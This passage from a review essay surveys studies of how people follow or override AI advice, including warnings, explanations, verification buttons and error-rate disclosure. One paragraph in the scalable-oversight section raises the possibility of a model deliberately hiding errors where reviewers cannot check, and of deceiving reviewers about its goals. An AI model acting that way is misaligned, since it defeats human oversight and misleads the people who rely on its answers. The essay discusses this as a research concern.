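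The high error rate in experiments also makes the total harm look too high. If 50 of 100 answers in an experiment are wrong and reviewers accept 40% of those, they accept 20 errors. If 2 of 100 are wrong in practice and reviewers accept 70% of those, they accept 1.4 on average. The pathologists' 12 harmful changes made up 0.2% of observations, but that figure is low partly because it includes all the cases in which the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the pathologists rejected nearly all of the AI's errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, reports that wrong AI advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the consequences worse.

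The balance of gains and losses matters more than the adoption rate in deciding whether to use a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported readers of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Individual readers may well have accepted some of the AI's mistakes, but AI-supported screening found more cancers overall.

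### Checking a model that knows more than its reviewer

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people, or weaker but trusted models, to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either unaided people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and worse the longer they talked to it. They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern fits this explanation, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

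That strategy helps less as models improve. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model's errors are spread evenly, the review raises accuracy from 75% to 80% for a weaker model and from 98% to 98.4% for a stronger one. The reviewer catches a fifth of the errors in both cases. But as models improve, their errors will probably fall increasingly on questions the reviewer can't answer either, and then the reviewer may catch almost none.

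Professionals already face this problem on some tasks. Working alone, the dermatologists answered 71% of their questions correctly, while a version of CORA running on GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger sample from the same collection. Even the weaker version the dermatologists used was right about 87% of the time, more often than they were after seeing its answers. In another trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Giving a human the final decision can therefore lower accuracy, because reviewers overrule right answers as well as wrong ones.

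A reviewer who objects to a third of a model's errors can still be valuable if each objection leads to a second, more careful check, because a false alarm then takes some time to resolve but doesn't cause a right answer to be rejected. In the experiments, one person's judgment was final. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates between models over several rounds, or about expert reviewers.

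Finding contradictions helped many of the successful participants in Study 1, but it may stop working against a model that is consistently wrong or is deliberately hiding an error. Such a model could also put its errors where reviewers are least able to check, a pattern that neither planted errors nor honest mistakes reproduce. Recchia and colleagues worry most about cases in which reviewers already expect a particular answer. For example, someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals will probably have seen it be right about many other things, and may work for a company that hopes it is.

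## Warnings, explanations and checking tools

Measures meant to stop people following an AI's errors can also make them reject its right answers. Suppose a chatbot contradicts people's first answers 100 times and is right 90 of those times. If a warning makes people reject an extra tenth of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, they will reject one more wrong answer and nine more right ones. Any test of such a measure should therefore check whether it makes people less likely to follow wrong advice alone, or all advice.

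Paying people and giving them feedback came close to passing this test in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and payment helped a little with Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, arguments for both answers seemed to reduce the influence of both right and wrong advice. Most other proposals change what people see on the screen.

### A stated error rate and a general warning

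*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with a simulated medical AI. Participants pretended to be doctors and decided whether tissue samples showed a made-up disease. They only had to judge whether each sample had more dark cells or more light ones. The AI labelled each of the first 60 samples "positive" or "negative". Ten of these labels were deliberately wrong, all on samples with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI. None of the experiments included a human adviser.

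In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. The groups did about equally well on the other samples.

The stated error rate therefore lowered the uptake of wrong advice but not of right advice. The task made this easy, because people get at most 6% of such samples wrong without help. A student who distrusted a right label could look at the sample and reach the same answer. On a question that students couldn't answer themselves, the same distrust might have led them to reject right answers.

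Vicente and Matute also conclude that stating the error rate is better than stating the accuracy. Their results don't establish this, because the 7-point difference between those two groups has a margin of error of about 12 points.

The students who read neither figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. But they followed more of its errors in the second half of the AI-assisted samples than in the first, while the "20% wrong" group stayed about as cautious as at the start. The warning may have worked by keeping students from trusting the AI more over time.

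The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that never received the AI's help. The table shows error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% |
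| Third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the third experiment, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute still conclude that it protected people's later decisions, because once the AI was off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, but the warned group did not. This evidence is indirect because it compares each group with people who had never used the AI. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the 9-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 9 points.

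If the later benefit is real, it may have been delayed because the AI's label appeared above every sample while the AI was on and outweighed a reminder given several minutes earlier. Once the AI was off, people had only what they had learned from its labels, and the warned group may have been slower to learn from them. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The difference between the two phases could also be due to chance. The estimate of a 3-point reduction with the AI on is imprecise enough to be compatible with the 13-point reduction in the second experiment. A rough average of the two is 9 points, with anything from 1 to 16 plausible. That is a useful reduction from one sentence of text, but the warned group in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors as people who worked without the AI.

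### Disclaimers on harder questions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested warnings on questions that people can't answer at a glance. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans two jars held. They then read advice from GPT-4o, but none from a human, and answered again. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random.

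One group saw the plain advice, another saw it with a disclaimer, a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted, and a fourth read advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. All three measures made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some cases, but people generally followed right advice less often too. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the two logic questions. Blanchard and colleagues call this the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

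Marking uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with a language model more often when the display marked uncertainty word by word. Marking uncertainty for each relation stated in the answer did not increase agreement, but people did less checking elsewhere. They may have treated the marks as a check the system had already done.

### Explanations of wrong advice

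A general warning can't show which answer is wrong. An explanation might, if the reasons for a wrong answer look weaker than the reasons for a right one. Cecil and colleagues tested this in three further experiments with the recruiting software AI-Hire, again planting errors in a quarter of its verdicts. Some students saw only the verdict on each CV, while others also saw an explanation. In two experiments the explanation was a heatmap that coloured the words that were supposedly important to the verdict. In the third it was a bar for each job requirement, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not.

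The percentages below are estimates from the published regressions for a typical student and CV.

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds per CV, no explanation | 81% | 41% | 40 points |
| 60 seconds per CV, heatmap | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| No time limit, no explanation | 77% | 33% | 44 points |
| No time limit, heatmap | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
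| Third experiment, no explanation | 78% | 36% | 42 points |
| Third experiment, bars | 80% | 35% | 45 points |

None of the differences between explained and unexplained advice was statistically significant. Students with heatmaps followed fewer planted errors than those without when they had 60 seconds, but more when they had unlimited time, and this reversal looks like chance. In a rough average of the three experiments, the effect of an explanation is somewhere between a 6-point drop and a 3-point rise in the percentage of planted errors followed.

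Cecil and colleagues found that the bars made students more confident in their decisions only when the advice was wrong. They had expected the bars to help because a row of green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable" is an obvious contradiction.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays did change people's behavior. The 240 German-speaking participants, who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, gave a verdict on each car. The researchers did not script its errors, but they chose the cars so that 75% of its verdicts were correct, as judged by three car experts. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

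| Display | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

With the richest display, people overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8% with the plain verdict. They also followed right advice more often, so their ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed. Because the adviser was usually right, following it more often raised the share of prices they judged correctly from 61.8% to 66.9%. They would have done better still by copying GPT-5.1 every time. By these figures, the display would have lowered their accuracy if the adviser had been right less than about 47% of the time.

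Showing people the two separate verdicts had an effect only when the verdicts agreed. People then followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so the second was hardly an independent opinion.

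Sources and visible contradictions may be more useful than explanations alone. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. But sources are not a reliable defence. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists gave up right answers far more often when a citation seemed to support the chatbot's wrong one.

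### A button for checking health claims

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a tool for checking a chatbot's answers. Their 477 participants thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one ready-made prompt and received an answer with a planted error, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. One group had no way to check the answer, a second saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong, a third could click a button to check whether evidence supported it, and a fourth had to click the button.

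In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that nearly half of the people who could choose whether to check the assistant's claims did so by clicking an icon. Those who clicked trusted the assistant less and were less likely to accept the false claim, but the icon's presence alone did not reduce trust. People found the false information more credible when the assistant's style was more conversational.

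The assistant gave only false answers, so the experiment can't show whether the tool lowered trust only in wrong advice or in correct advice too. A good checking site should confirm true answers and might even increase trust in them, but the experiment didn't test this. It also measured belief rather than decisions and had no human adviser.

People who chose to click may already have been doubtful. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that prompts to check AI search results did not make people more likely to check them. People were more likely to check when they already doubted the information, and less likely when it came from a highly credible source. If the same is true of chatbots, an optional button will be least useful to people who find the wrong answer convincing. Requiring everyone to click the button would reach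 them, but few people would put up with that on every answer.

Checking also has to show people whether an answer is right. Liao and Sundar's participants could quickly find out whether evidence supported the claim. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had to look for evidence themselves, and on average their research made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, many people who wanted to verify the model's answers still failed to find and correct the errors.

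A feature that improves a chatbot's answers can make people check them less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Two of the three answers each person received contained a planted error that broke one of the stated requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. These participants were more satisfied but spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

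Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI. In a pilot study with 21 other people, six noticed an answer that broke a requirement, and only one noticed an answer that contradicted its own source.

### Revealing that an adviser is usually wrong

Another approach is to tell people how accurate the adviser has been on the task at hand. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with 545 Americans and transcripts from a 1950s television show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed which one in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and chose between those and their own.

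GPT-4 made the guesses, and its errors were natural. The researchers selected the transcripts so that it was right about one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants learned this score before choosing.

The table shows the share of all transcripts in which people replaced their own guess with a different one from the AI, and how this changed their accuracy.

| AI's score | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Accuracy, score hidden | Accuracy, score shown |
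|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When the score was hidden, people relied about equally on all three versions of the AI. On average, they expected it to get three out of five right, which was true only of the best version. Showing the score made people rely less on the two worse versions without significantly affecting their reliance on the best one.

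The gain in accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. With the worst AI, people ended up right about 25% of the time when they knew its score and 26% when they didn't. The informed group's accuracy didn't fall from its first guesses, but those happened to be worse than the other group's (about 25% right, compared with 31%). The drop in switching is stronger evidence that disclosing the AI's score helped. But informed people still switched to the worst AI's guess in 14% of transcripts, although picking a contestant at random would have been right more often.

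Disclosure therefore passes a version of the test, because it reduced reliance on bad advisers without reducing reliance on the good one. But it can't help people tell a good adviser's errors from its right answers, and those errors matter most with a capable chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single accuracy score that applies to every subject. It may answer 95% of physics questions correctly but do much worse on local tax rules, and a high overall score could make people less careful about its tax answers.

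### The same measures on a human expert's advice

None of these trials applied its countermeasure to wrong advice from a human expert. Cecil and colleagues attributed wrong advice to a human colleague in their earlier experiments, but that advice came without reasons. In Zhang's trial, which came closest, some students read GPT-3.5's reasoning under an "expert" label, but Zhang did not test whether the reasoning helped them catch more errors under one label than under the other.

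We therefore cannot tell whether these measures correct a problem specific to AI advice or one common to advice in general. Vicente and Matute cite earlier research in which warnings reduced the influence of biased search results and protected people's memories from misinformation, so warnings probably help with more than AI advice. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same labels above the tissue samples, telling one group that the labels came from an AI and another that they came from an experienced pathologist, and warning half of each group that 20% of the labels are wrong.

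If the warning reduced errors equally whether the advice was attributed to the AI or to a pathologist, people would seem to need reminding that any adviser can be wrong. If it worked only for the AI, people might already be allowing for a pathologist's mistakes, or they might trust the pathologist too much to heed it. Error rates without a warning would help show which explanation is right. This matters to hospitals that put warnings on their software but not on their consultants' opinions, because staff might then rely more on consultants who make just as many mistakes.
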